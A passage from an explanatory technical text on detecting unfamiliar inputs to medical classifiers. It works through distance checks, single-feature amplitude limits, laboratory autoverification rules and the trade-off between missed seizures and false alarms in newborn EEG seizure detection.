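Without a common scale, the feature with the largest numbers dominates the distance. Suppose amplitude has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, while rhythmicity runs from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Epoch A differs from a stored example by 5 microvolts in amplitude and 0.8 in rhythmicity. Epoch B differs from the same example by 20 microvolts and matches it in rhythmicity.

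In the original units, A is 5.1 away and B is 20 away, so B looks much stranger. After scaling, A is 8.0 away and B is only 1.0 away. The scaled result is more sensible because a 20-microvolt difference is ordinary in these data, while a 0.8 difference in rhythmicity is very large. Without scaling, recording amplitude in millivolts instead of microvolts would also have reversed the order.

The mean and standard deviation must come from the training data. If the system recalculated them for each new recording, a baby whose amplitude was three times too high throughout would look normal, because scaling would remove the difference the check is supposed to find.

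Scaling gives every feature equal weight, so if five features all reflect amplitude, an amplitude change counts five times. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) reduced such overlap in a system that checks computer-drawn outlines of organs. They removed features until no two had a correlation above 0.90, which left 6 of 14 shape measurements for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus, a part of the brain. They also dropped features that hardly varied and those with many extreme values.

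A large number of features can make an outlier hard to detect even if none of the features overlap. Suppose the p features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random examples then averages 2p, so the typical distance is about √(2p). This typical distance grows with p, but the spread of distances stays at about 1.

With 22 features, the typical distance from an ordinary input to the training examples is 6.6. If one feature is 5 standard deviations too high and the other 21 are ordinary, the typical distance rises to 8.2, and the check has a fair chance of detecting the increase. With 1,000 features, the two figures are 44.7 and 45.0. That difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, although the faulty feature is just as abnormal as before. A separate limit on one feature, such as the Helsinki detector's limit on amplitude,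 avoids this problem.

Real features are rarely independent, so 1,000 of them may behave more like a few dozen independent ones. Still, adding features to an outlier detector "just in case" can make it worse. Leaving out too many is also risky, because the detector can only detect differences in the features it measures.

### Gaps in the training data

A nearest-neighbour check rejects inputs in any region with too few training examples, even if the region lies between two familiar groups. In the earlier two-feature example, ordinary epochs clustered around (2, 2) and seizures around (6, 6). An epoch at (4, 4) is 2.8 from the centre of each cluster. If the clusters are tight and the distance limit is 1.5, the system rejects it.

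That epoch might come from a mild seizure or the start of a stronger one. If the training data contained only clear-cut examples, perhaps because the developer kept only epochs all the experts agreed on, the gap comes from how the developer chose the data. With "no seizure" as the safe default, the system would then fail to report a range of mild seizures.

Raising the limit to 3 would admit every input in the gap, but it would also admit inputs up to 3 away on the outer sides of both clusters, where there is no reason to trust the classifier. Collecting examples from the gap is a better solution.

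### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary of them. It measures how far an input is from the mean of the training data, taking into account how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the list of feature means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of features varies together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

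Mahalanobis distance improves on simple scaling when features are correlated. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and both are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A patient at (2, 2) has high values of both, and a patient at (2, −2) has a high haemoglobin with a low haematocrit. Both patients are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second patient therefore stands out, and that combination of results probably reflects a laboratory error.

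Points at equal Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two features. This suits data that follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-featured version of the bell curve, but can fail badly on data with other shapes. If a developer fits one Gaussian to all the epochs in the two-cluster example, the mean is (4, 4), in the middle of the gap between the clusters. An input there has a distance of zero, so it looks more familiar than any training example.

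Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class usually fixes this. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, give the standard version, which calculates a mean and covariance for each class and uses the distance to the nearest class. But the problem returns if a class contains distinct groups. "No seizure" covers several sleep states, wakefulness and movement, so its mean may not resemble any of them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) treats Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as opposite extremes, because the first imposes a compact shape on the data while the second follows its local structure.

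Mahalanobis distance has the practical advantage that the hospital doesn't need the training examples once the developer has calculated the means and covariances. A nearest-neighbour system must keep features from every patient it compares against, which may be a privacy problem if the developer wants to distribute the system to other hospitals.

### Local outlier factor

Requiring the k-th nearest neighbour to be within a limit is the same as requiring at least k training examples within a fixed radius. Togaware's *DATA MINING* points out that a fixed radius works poorly when the data are dense in some places and sparse in others. For example, seizures might vary widely while epochs of quiet sleep are nearly identical. A limit loose enough to accept most seizures would also accept some very unusual epochs of quiet sleep.

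Local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares an input's isolation with that of its neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

- reach(x, y) = the larger of d(x, y) and the distance from y to its own k-th neighbour
- density(x) = 1 / (mean reach from x to its k nearest neighbours)
- LOF(x) = (mean density of those k neighbours) / density(x).

A factor near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher factor means it is more isolated. In the four-corner example with k = 3, every corner has a density of 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 and a factor of 1. The input at (4, 3) has a density of 1 / 4.11 = 0.24, so its factor is 2.9.

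If everything is ten times smaller, the square has sides of 0.1 and the new input is at (0.4, 0.3). The mean nearest-neighbour distance falls to 0.41, below the limit of 1.5, so the plain distance check accepts the input, even though the local outlier factor is still 2.9.

Tiny, harmless differences can produce a high factor near a very dense cluster. The adjustment therefore helps only if small departures from that cluster make the classifier less reliable.

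### Distances inside a neural network

The Helsinki detector uses features that people designed, whereas a neural network learns its own. Each layer of the network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, and a developer can compare two images by measuring the distance between the lists that a layer produces for them. Developers usually use the last layer before the network's answer.

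Sun and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network represented each image with 512 features. They showed it images from five other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They set the limit so that the detector accepted 95% of the familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted (the missed outliers).

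Nearest-neighbour distance missed 29.15% of outliers on average, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. However, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. On house numbers, it missed only 9%, while nearest-neighbour distance missed 28%. Mahalanobis distance had the worse average because it missed 68% and 84% on two collections of scenes, so the average doesn't show which method will do better on a particular kind of outlier.

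Training the network to place images of the same class close together made a larger difference, reducing missed outliers to 11.07% for nearest neighbours and 16.52% for Mahalanobis distance. Local outlier factor missed 40.06% with the same features. The ordinary network did much worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Nearest neighbours missed 55% of outliers there, and Mahalanobis distance missed 87%.

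Sun and colleagues also found that they had to normalise the features by dividing each image's list by its overall length:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the list of features and ‖φ(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In their ImageNet experiment, this reduced missed outliers by 61% to about 38%, so without it the detector let nearly all of them through. The reason is that familiar images tend to produce longer lists, with larger numbers, and can therefore be far apart even when they are similar. Normalising leaves only the proportions between the features.

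This differs from the scaling in step 2, and it could be harmful with hand-designed EEG features. If an artefact made every feature ten times too large, normalising would remove the evidence of the artefact.

Searching only a sample of the training images is faster. On ImageNet, keeping a random 1% of them raised the share of outliers missed only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A smaller reference set could be useful on a bedside device, although a random 1% might contain no examples of a rare disease.

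### Which layer to use

The last layer keeps what the network needs for its task and may lose other information. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on chest X-rays by measuring Mahalanobis distance at every stage of a network. They added grey squares to some images and white rings to others. Each artefact was easiest to detect at a different depth, and a combination of layers tuned to one artefact worked less well on the other.

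They then tried two real differences. First, they labelled about half of the frontal X-rays in a large public collection by hand, trained a network on patients without medical devices, and tested whether the detector flagged patients with pacemakers. Second, they trained a network on men and tested whether the detector flagged women. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.57 for pacemakers and 0.56 for women, barely above chance. Using the best layer for each test raised the AUROC to 0.75 and 0.72, but the best layer differed between the tests, and a hospital can't choose the best layer for an outlier it hasn't seen yet.

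The researchers then used four detectors at different depths and rejected an image if any detector did. When the system had to detect both pacemakers and women, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on familiar images and outliers) was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination of layers. The researchers set the four rejection limits using the same kinds of outliers they tested on, so 71.4% is closer to a best case than to a forecast of performance in practice. Each additional detector also adds another chance of rejecting a familiar image by mistake.

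### Results on medical images

Good results on photographs do not reliably predict good results on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images, covering tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. On near outliers, which differ only subtly from the training data, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.72. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.79 when it used the last layer and 0.96 when it combined many layers, while the network's own confidence scored 0.53. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, nearest-neighbour distance did better than Mahalanobis distance on average.

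The method reached 0.96 with layer weights tuned on examples of outliers, which a hospital may not have. It also relied heavily on differences between scanners and laboratories, which affect the colours and edges that early layers pick up. It did much worse on tissue slides that showed a different type of tumour but came from the same scanner and institution. A hospital would presumably want to catch that kind of outlier more than a slight change in colour.

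Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.98 on near outliers among the brain scans but only 0.55 in surgical video. On far outliers in the video task, such as images of eye operations, it scored 0.38, meaning that these images tended to be closer to the training data than familiar ones were. The network had learned to recognise instruments used in gall bladder surgery, and the features it had learned for this evidently weren't suited to recognising eye surgery as unfamiliar.

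In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that outline the liver on scans, a step in planning radiotherapy. They counted a scan as an outlier if the network's outline had less than 95% overlap with the correct one, but lowered the cut-off to 80% for one network that almost never reached 95%.

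The large number of features was a serious problem. For one network, inverting the covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance took 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes, yet the method performed no better than chance. Nearest-neighbour distance took less than a second for all 27 test scans. The researchers reduced the number of features, either by averaging neighbouring values or by finding a few combinations that captured most of the variation. The table gives the AUROC for each approach, with the best reduction for each method.

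| Test scans | Mahalanobis, all features | Nearest neighbours, all features | Mahalanobis, reduced | Nearest neighbours, reduced | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 MRI scans, 14 of them outliers | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 352 MRI scans, 7 outliers | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Same 352 scans with another network, 349 outliers | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
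| 248 CT scans, 22 outliers | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Nearest neighbours clearly did better before reduction, but the two methods performed similarly afterwards. Some of the figures are based on very few scans. The 0.98 in the third row, for example, depends on how the detector ranked three good outlines among 352. Woodland and colleagues reported results for each method's best setting, so a hospital that had to choose its settings in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

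For the 27 MRI scans, the best k was 256, the largest value tested, with only 337 training scans. The method therefore measured the distance from an input to its 256th closest training scan, which is roughly how far the input lies from most of the training data rather than from a few similar patients. That may explain why its results were so close to those of Mahalanobis distance.

More recent work also suggests that the choice of features matters more than the choice between these distances. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a modified Mahalanobis distance missed fewer abnormalities in tissue slides than several competing detectors. But Joham and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did poorly on prostate scans when they used features of the whole image, because those features mostly captured how scans from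 a given hospital looked. When they gave more weight to the area inside the computer's outline and drew the outline on the image, the error in ranking scans within each hospital fell from 7.3 to 3.0, where 0 is perfect. Simple measurements of the outline's shape did about as well, at 2.8.

Joham and colleagues also show that ranking scans from all hospitals together can make a detector look better than it is. The average overlap between the computer's outline and the correct one ranged from 18% at one hospital to 89% at another, so a detector can score well just by recognising which hospital a scan came from, even if it can't tell a good outline from a bad one within that hospital.

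Distance is only an indirect sign that the classifier is wrong. In the liver study, both distance methods gave unusually high scores to six images from one patient with a large tumour, although the quality of the outlines varied widely. Rainey and colleagues trained a network on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. The nearest-neighbour check then rejected 66% of the images without the noise, even though the network classified 98% of those rejected images correctly. The check was more useful on real radar images, where the same network correctly classified 52% of the rejected images and 76% of the accepted ones. An unusually clean EEG could also be an outlier if most of the training recordings were noisy, and the system might then discard a correct seizure detection.

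## Adding limits on single features

A nearest-neighbour distance adds up the differences across all features, so an input that is extreme in one feature and ordinary in the rest can go undetected. A single-feature limit is a threshold on one measured quantity, added to catch such inputs. The system rejects any input beyond the threshold, whatever its other features.

In the earlier example with 22 independent features, two typical inputs lie about 6.6 apart. An input with an amplitude 4 standard deviations above the mean and otherwise typical features lies about 7.7 from a typical one. That is only 16% further, and about one in eight pairs of typical inputs is at least that far apart. Amplitude would have to be about 11.5 standard deviations from the mean to double the typical distance.

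A limit of 3.5 standard deviations on amplitude alone would reject this input. If amplitude followed a bell curve, the limit would also reject about 1 ordinary input in 4,000. Real amplitudes tend to include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the true rate would probably be higher.

### The Helsinki rule

The Helsinki detector combines the two checks. It rejects an epoch if

neighbour distance > distance limit OR EEG amplitude > amplitude limit.

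Tapani and colleagues added the epoch's maximum amplitude as a feature because some of their original features were not well suited to finding outliers. They tuned the amplitude and distance limits on the training data and made the amplitude limit the stricter of the two. If the two checks are combined with "OR", an epoch is rejected when it fails either one. With "AND", it is rejected only when it fails both, so the amplitude limit could not serve its purpose of rejecting epochs that the distance check accepts.

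The amplitude limit can also help when the training data contain artefacts, because the distance check then treats similar artefacts as familiar. The Helsinki training data may well contain them. In *Automated detection and removal of flat line segments and large amplitude fluctuations*, Tamburro, Jansen and colleagues (2022) ran an artefact rule on 22 recordings from a public Helsinki collection of 79 babies. The detector appears to have been trained on this collection. On average, the rule marked 41% of the signal as large fluctuations of the kind that movement produces. Even if half of that was marked wrongly, many of the stored examples could be artefacts.

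### What an amplitude limit catches and what it can lose

Amplitude is a good feature to limit because movement and electrode faults often produce signals much larger than the brain's. In babies at full-term age, brain activity doesn't normally exceed about 100 microvolts (µV), according to Tamburro and colleagues.

However, many false alarms come from smaller signals. *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues, 2016) sorted the false detections of an early version of ANSeR by cause, using 1,263 hours of EEG from 20 babies. At the middle of three alarm settings, movement and bad electrodes caused about 5% of the false detections, while breathing caused 48% and sweat 19%. A few babies can account for most of the false detections from one cause. At the most sensitive setting, one baby produced 232 of the 278 from breathing.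 In the review by Temko and colleagues, detached electrodes were the leading artefact, so the benefit of an amplitude limit probably varies a lot between wards.

Real seizures can also have high amplitudes. The definition in *Neonatal Seizures* requires a repetitive, evolving pattern of at least 2 µV that lasts at least 10 seconds, with no maximum amplitude. Mathieson and colleagues found that the detector was more likely to catch a seizure with a high amplitude, even after adjusting for its length, its rhythmicity and the number of channels involved. The seizures it missed tended to be short and small, and arguably mattered less to the baby. An amplitude limit that is too strict will therefore remove some of the seizures that the classifier is best at finding.

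Using the maximum makes this worse, because one brief spike is enough to discard 16 seconds of EEG. Some researchers limit the mean amplitude of an epoch instead, so a single spike matters less.

An amplitude limit also affects some babies much more than others. Raurale, Boylan and colleagues applied amplitude limits to 338 one-hour recordings from 91 babies who had lacked oxygen at birth (*Grading hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy in neonatal EEG with convolutional neural networks*, 2021). The share of signal over the limits ranged from 0 to 71% per recording, with a median of 2.5%. The babies with the mildest EEG abnormalities had the most artefact, perhaps because doctors cooled and sedated the sicker ones, who then moved less. This pattern suits a "no seizure" default if the milder cases also have fewer seizures, but in the worst recording the default would have covered about 43 minutes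 of the hour.

Raurale and colleagues also tested their own classifier, which graded the severity of brain injury. Artefact made up 6.2% of the signal in the hours it graded correctly and 4.7% in the hours it graded incorrectly, a difference that could be due to chance. High amplitude therefore did not predict when that classifier would fail. Seizure detection may be different, because a single bad stretch of signal can set off an alarm, whereas the grading system took a majority vote over the hour.

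### Artefact rules for newborn EEG

Several groups have published amplitude limits for newborn EEG. *NEURAL* (O'Toole and Boylan, 2017) describes a free software package whose default limit is suitable for very premature babies.

| Source | Babies | Amplitude limit | What the rule marks or removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Toole and Boylan | Born before 32 weeks | 1,500 µV | The segment and a 10-second margin, on all channels |
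| Raurale and colleagues, first pass | Full term | 300 µV | 10 seconds on each side, on every channel on that side of the head |
| Raurale and colleagues, second pass | Full term | 100 µV | The peak and a 3-second margin, on that channel |
| Tamburro and colleagues | Full-term age | 150 µV, or 100 µV with another sign of artefact | The whole window of 2 or 3 seconds |

The highest limit is fifteen times the lowest, partly because younger babies have larger brain signals. The groups also filter the EEG differently before they measure it, so a developer who copies a limit without copying the filter may reject quite different inputs.

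The rule of Tamburro and colleagues always removes a window above 150 µV. It treats windows between 100 and 150 µV as doubtful, and removes one only if it also has a lot of high-frequency activity, which suggests muscle, or if the rule has already removed a neighbouring window. It also removes any window with a jump between successive samples of more than 4.5 times a typical value for that channel. The typical value comes from the recording itself, so a recording that is bad throughout would raise the limit.

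Signals can also be abnormally quiet. The trace goes flat when the electrodes lose contact with the recording equipment. Tamburro and colleagues detect this by checking whether the slope of the signal has almost stopped changing, and they remove the stretch only if about three quarters of the channels are flat at the same time. They found no flat stretches that the rule had missed, but it would ignore a single dead electrode, which they assume someone has already dealt with. O'Toole and Boylan's package checks each channel and removes runs of zeros longer than a second, since some monitors write zeros while they test the electrodes. By default, it then fills the gaps with a smooth curve, which could hide the problem from any outlier detector that runs afterwards.

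To test the rule for large fluctuations, Tamburro and colleagues had a clinician mark artefacts in 20 minutes of EEG from each of 16 babies. With 3-second windows, the median accuracy was 0.91 and the rule found 91% of the artefact. The false discovery rate was 0.37, so 37% of what the rule removed was not artefact. About 20% of the signal was artefact, so in 100 minutes of EEG the rule would remove roughly 18 or 19 minutes of artefact and 11 minutes of good signal. With 1-second windows, the false discovery rate fell to 0.18, but the rule found only 83% of the artefact.

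The researchers consider this loss acceptable because newborn recordings often last for hours. That is reasonable for their own sleep-stage classifier, whose median accuracy rose from 39% to 50% after they removed the artefacts, but less reasonable for a seizure detector that reports "no seizure" for everything it removes. They also tested the rule only on recordings without seizures and warn that it might not work when seizures are present, so their results don't show how many seizures it would discard.

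### Limits in the clinical laboratory

Laboratories use single-feature limits to decide which blood results a computer can release and which a specialist must check. *Assessing Model Applicability* suggests two kinds that would also work for classifiers. Feasibility limits exclude values that no real patient could have. Linearity limits mark the range in which an analyser's reading is proportional to the true concentration. A result beyond a linearity limit may come from a very ill patient, so it is best to measure again. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish hospital laboratory where staff or the analyser dilute such a sample and repeat the test.

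Other limits flag results that are probably real and urgent. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot) of 70 seconds or more prompts a specialist to check the result and phone the clinicians immediately. The Helsinki amplitude limit instead suppresses alerts when the value is extreme.

Single-feature limits are also easy to explain. Çinpolat's system shows the specialist which rule stopped a result. A nurse who saw "amplitude too high" would have a reason to check the electrodes, but would not know what to do about a large distance in a 22-dimensional space.

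Limits should also cover missing data. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system developed in Shanghai that doesn't assess a report until all its results are ready. The clotting-test system holds back every sample if the laboratory has no quality-control result from the past 24 hours.

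Missing values can defeat a classifier's distance check. Suppose 11 of the 22 features are missing and the software fills them in with the training average. Each filled-in feature adds 1 instead of 2 to the squared distance from a typical training example. The distance falls from √44 ≈ 6.6 to √33 ≈ 5.7, so an input with half its data missing looks more familiar than a complete one. A developer should count the missing values before filling them in, and reject the input if there are too many.

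### How false rejections add up

Every extra limit is another chance to reject a good input. If there are m independent limits and each rejects a share q of good inputs, the share rejected by at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If twenty limits each independently reject 0.5% of good inputs, together they reject about 9.5%. To keep the total at 1%, each limit could reject only about 0.05%. Real features are correlated, so their limits reject more of the same inputs and the total is lower. If all twenty limits rejected the same inputs, the total would be 0.5%.

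Laboratories encounter the same problem when they check an analyser by testing control samples, whose correct values they know. Westgard, in *QC*, gives the figures for a rule that rejects a batch if any control is more than 2 standard deviations from its mean. The rule rejects 5% of good batches with one control, 9% with two, 14% with three and 18% with four.

In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, Westgard offers two remedies. The first is to combine only rules that rarely reject a good batch, such as a 3-standard-deviation limit, which wrongly rejects about 1% of batches with two to four controls. The second is to treat the 2-standard-deviation limit as a warning and reject the batch only if a stricter rule confirms the problem. The 100–150 µV band in Tamburro and colleagues' EEG rule works in much the same way.

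Rejections can also add up across the results in a sample. In Çinpolat's laboratory, 71% of individual results passed all the checks, but only 21% of tubes had every result pass. If results were independent, four or five results per tube would be enough to produce that drop.

Sometimes one rule causes most of the rejections. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, a study of a blood test for diabetes, four checks stopped 0.33%, 1.09%, 0.87% and 14.15% of results, so loosening the first three would hardly have reduced the workload. The Helsinki detector has only one single-feature limit, which keeps this problem small. Limiting all 22 features would catch more kinds of fault, but each limit would have to be very loose.

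### Physiology or percentiles

A developer can base a limit on what a body can plausibly produce, as with the 150 µV limit, or on percentiles of past data. Zhu and colleagues used percentiles from about 114,000 reports. For ALT, a liver enzyme, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles were 6 and 152 units per litre, and the 0.1th and 99.9th were 2 and 1,159.

Percentile limits can be set for any feature, including abstract EEG measures with no known physiological maximum. But they reject a fixed share of the data used to set them, even if nothing is wrong with it, and the rejected values may simply come from the sickest patients. Limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles reject 5% of results for each test, so they would reject 43% of reports that contain 11 independent liver tests.

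Percentiles can also become outdated when the patients or equipment change. In the Helsinki training recordings, a quarter of the non-seizure epochs scored above 74.8 on one measure of signal energy, compared with nearly half in the new recordings. Physiological limits can cause similar problems if the developer applies them to the wrong group. For example, a limit for full-term babies can remove the normal EEG of premature babies.

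Zhu and colleagues compared limits chosen by experienced staff with limits based on percentiles, keeping the rest of the system the same. An expert panel had reviewed 20,996 reports and found 1,808 that should not pass. The staff's limits caught 88.8% of these but let only 49.5% of all reports through without a manual check. The percentile limits caught 77.2% and let 70.6% through. Switching to percentile limits avoided 4,217 unnecessary checks but missed 209 more bad reports, or about 20 checks avoided per extra miss. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed report does. Because the staff's limits were stricter, the comparison doesn't show that percentile limits would do worse at the same strictness.

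Percentiles from one hospital may not suit another. Of the 20 laboratories that tried the Shanghai limits, one passed only 43% of its reports. When it used its own data to recalculate the limits on changes between successive results, its improvement over the original system rose from 19% to 49%.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, the laboratory calculated percentiles from six years of results and reviewed them with hormone specialists before setting its limits.

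### Impossible combinations of ordinary values

Single-feature limits can't detect a problem that lies in the relationship between features. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't exceed the total. Under the percentile limits of Zhu and colleagues, total bilirubin can range from 3.7 to 45.4 micromoles per litre and direct bilirubin from 1.1 to 27.2. A report with a total of 10 and a direct value of 20 is impossible, but it passes both limits.

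Zhu and colleagues' system also checks relationships between results, such as whether total bilirubin exceeds direct bilirubin. They point out that a drug or a fault in drawing up the sample may disturb these relationships without making any single result extreme. Contamination from a drip can do the same. According to *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, it lowers all the counts and concentrations in a blood count together. If a tenth of the sample is drip fluid, each of these falls by about 10%, and most could still be within their limits.

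A combination rule can also help explain an extreme value. A potassium above 7 millimoles per litre may be a medical emergency, or it may come from EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes that can raise potassium and lower calcium. Çinpolat's laboratory suspects EDTA if calcium, magnesium or the enzyme ALP is also low.

Such rules catch only the patterns their designers anticipated. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes a rule for detecting samples contaminated with glucose from a drip. The rule flags samples with a glucose above 44 millimoles per litre and an anion gap (a figure calculated from the salts in the blood) of 15 or less. In use, it caught only 14 of 43 contaminated samples. A general distance check doesn't need anyone to predict the pattern, so it is worth keeping alongside the specific rules.

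## Setting the thresholds and counting both kinds of error

Distance checks and single-feature limits both reject an input when a value crosses a threshold, which the developer has to choose. A stricter threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more familiar inputs. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how it affects the system's alarms.

### Two pairs of errors

The outlier detector's false rejections and missed outliers (unfamiliar inputs that it lets through) don't correspond one-to-one with the whole system's missed detections and false alarms.

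With "no seizure" as the safe default, rejecting an epoch changes the output only if the classifier would have raised an alarm. Wrongly rejecting a seizure-free epoch therefore does no harm, and can help if the classifier would have raised a false alarm. Correctly rejecting an outlier can still cause a missed detection if a rare disorder produces an unusual seizure that the classifier would have caught. Failing to reject an outlier does harm only if the classifier gets it wrong.

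So the detector's own error rates don't tell a hospital what it needs to know. Two other figures do: the share of correct detections that the detector rejects, a, and the share of false alarms that it rejects, b. With a negative default,

new sensitivity = old sensitivity × (1 − a)

new specificity = 1 − (1 − old specificity) × (1 − b).

To measure a and b, a developer has to run the system on recordings that experts have labelled, once with the outlier detector and once without.

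### How many false alarms is a missed seizure worth?

Suppose there are 10,000 epochs, 200 of them with seizures, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The outlier detector rejects 10% of the correct detections and 40% of the false alarms. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Classifier alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 160 | 144 |
| Missed detections | 40 | 56 |
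| False alarms | 196 | about 118 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98.8% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 45% | 55% |

Rejection removes about 78 false alarms and adds 16 missed detections, or 4.9 false alarms per extra miss. It therefore pays only if one extra miss costs less than about 4.9 false alarms. In general,

break-even = (b / a) × (false alarms / correct detections),

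where the counts are those of the classifier alone. Here that is 4 × 1.225 = 4.9.

The break-even rises quickly as seizures become rarer, because there are fewer detections to lose but almost as many false alarms to remove. The next table varies only how common seizures are.

| Seizure epochs in 10,000 | Detections lost | False alarms removed | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 72 | 0.9 |
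| 500 | 40 | 76 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 16 | 78 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 80 | 49.9 |

If a missed seizure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, rejection is worthwhile only when seizures take up less than about 1% of the recording. Tapani and colleagues report that the babies with seizures in the new Helsinki recordings had a median of 42 minutes of seizure each, in recordings that typically lasted 78 hours, which is 0.9% of the time. With the invented error rates above, rejection would break even for such a baby if a missed seizure were about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

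However, the middle half of these babies had between 11 and 163 minutes of seizure. Over 78 hours, the break-even would be about 42 for a baby at the lower end and less than 3 for one at the upper end. A single setting can therefore be worthwhile on average but not for the babies with the most seizure time.

A hospital can also estimate the break-even from its alarm log, since it only needs the ratio of false alarms to real ones. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* cites studies of a wearable seizure detector in which only about 15% of alerts were real, and everyday activities such as brushing teeth caused some of the rest. That is about 5.7 false alarms for each real one. Discarding alarms at random would also remove about 5.7 false alarms per missed seizure, so a high break-even doesn't show that the outlier detector is better than chance.

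A better test of outlier rejection is to compare it with simply raising the classifier's alarm threshold, which also gives up some detections to avoid false alarms. *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices* describes a survey that offered parents a range of trade-offs between missed seizures and false alarms, chosen to reflect current devices. At 70% sensitivity, 67% of alarms were real, compared with 50% at 80% sensitivity and 33% at 90%. These figures imply about 35, 80 and 180 false alarms per 100 seizures, respectively. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% would therefore avoid about 10 false alarms for each additional missed seizure, and lowering it from 80% to 70% would avoid 4.5.

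These figures are for home devices rather than newborn EEG, but they suggest that 4.9 is not obviously a good trade-off. If raising the alarm threshold could bring the example system down to 144 detections with fewer than 118 false alarms, using the outlier detector would be worse than raising the threshold.

### Which epochs to count

If a developer scores only the accepted inputs, the results may not show the drawbacks of rejecting the rest. Hendrickx and colleagues call this measure "prediction quality" and note that it trades off against coverage, the share of inputs for which the system makes a prediction.

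Suppose the outlier detector in the example also rejects 4 of the 40 seizure epochs that the classifier would have missed. The system then accepts 180 seizure epochs and detects 144 of them, or 80%. Sensitivity seems unchanged, although 16 more seizure epochs go undetected. When the safe default is "no seizure", the system has given an answer for every rejected epoch, so all of them should be counted.

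Another measure in the survey counts a rejection as a success whenever the classifier would have been wrong. This makes sense if a clinician reviews the rejected input. But if the system labels rejected inputs negative by default, the measure would count those 4 rejected seizures as successes even though nobody detected them.

### Setting the limit at a percentile

The simplest way to choose a limit is to decide what share of familiar inputs to accept. The developer sets aside some familiar recordings, measures each epoch's distance from the training data, and sorts the distances. With 1,000 epochs and a target of 95%, the limit is the 950th smallest distance. Sun and colleagues set their limit this way and point out that it requires no examples of outliers.

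The method works only if the outlier score can exceed the highest score in the training data. Otherwise, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, a threshold above that score rejects nothing, and one below it rejects training examples. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem because it keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data.

A bigger problem is that an overall percentile doesn't protect the rare class. Accepting 95% of 10,000 epochs means rejecting 500, and only 200 epochs in the example are seizures, so the detector could reject every seizure epoch and still meet its target. This is an extreme case, but seizures may well lie further from their neighbours than quiet sleep does, since they are rarer and more varied. A developer should therefore check the rejection rate for seizure epochs separately.

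The percentile also does not control the rate of missed outliers. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) tested a classifier on skin conditions that were missing from its training data. The best version had an AUROC of 0.83, but holding one of the outlier detector's two error rates at 5% left the other at 61%.

### Tuning the limits together with the classifier

Tapani and colleagues instead chose five settings together, looking for the combination that gave the best agreement with the experts on the training recordings. The settings were the number of neighbours, the distance limit, the amplitude limit, the alarm threshold and the "collar", which extends each detected seizure in time.

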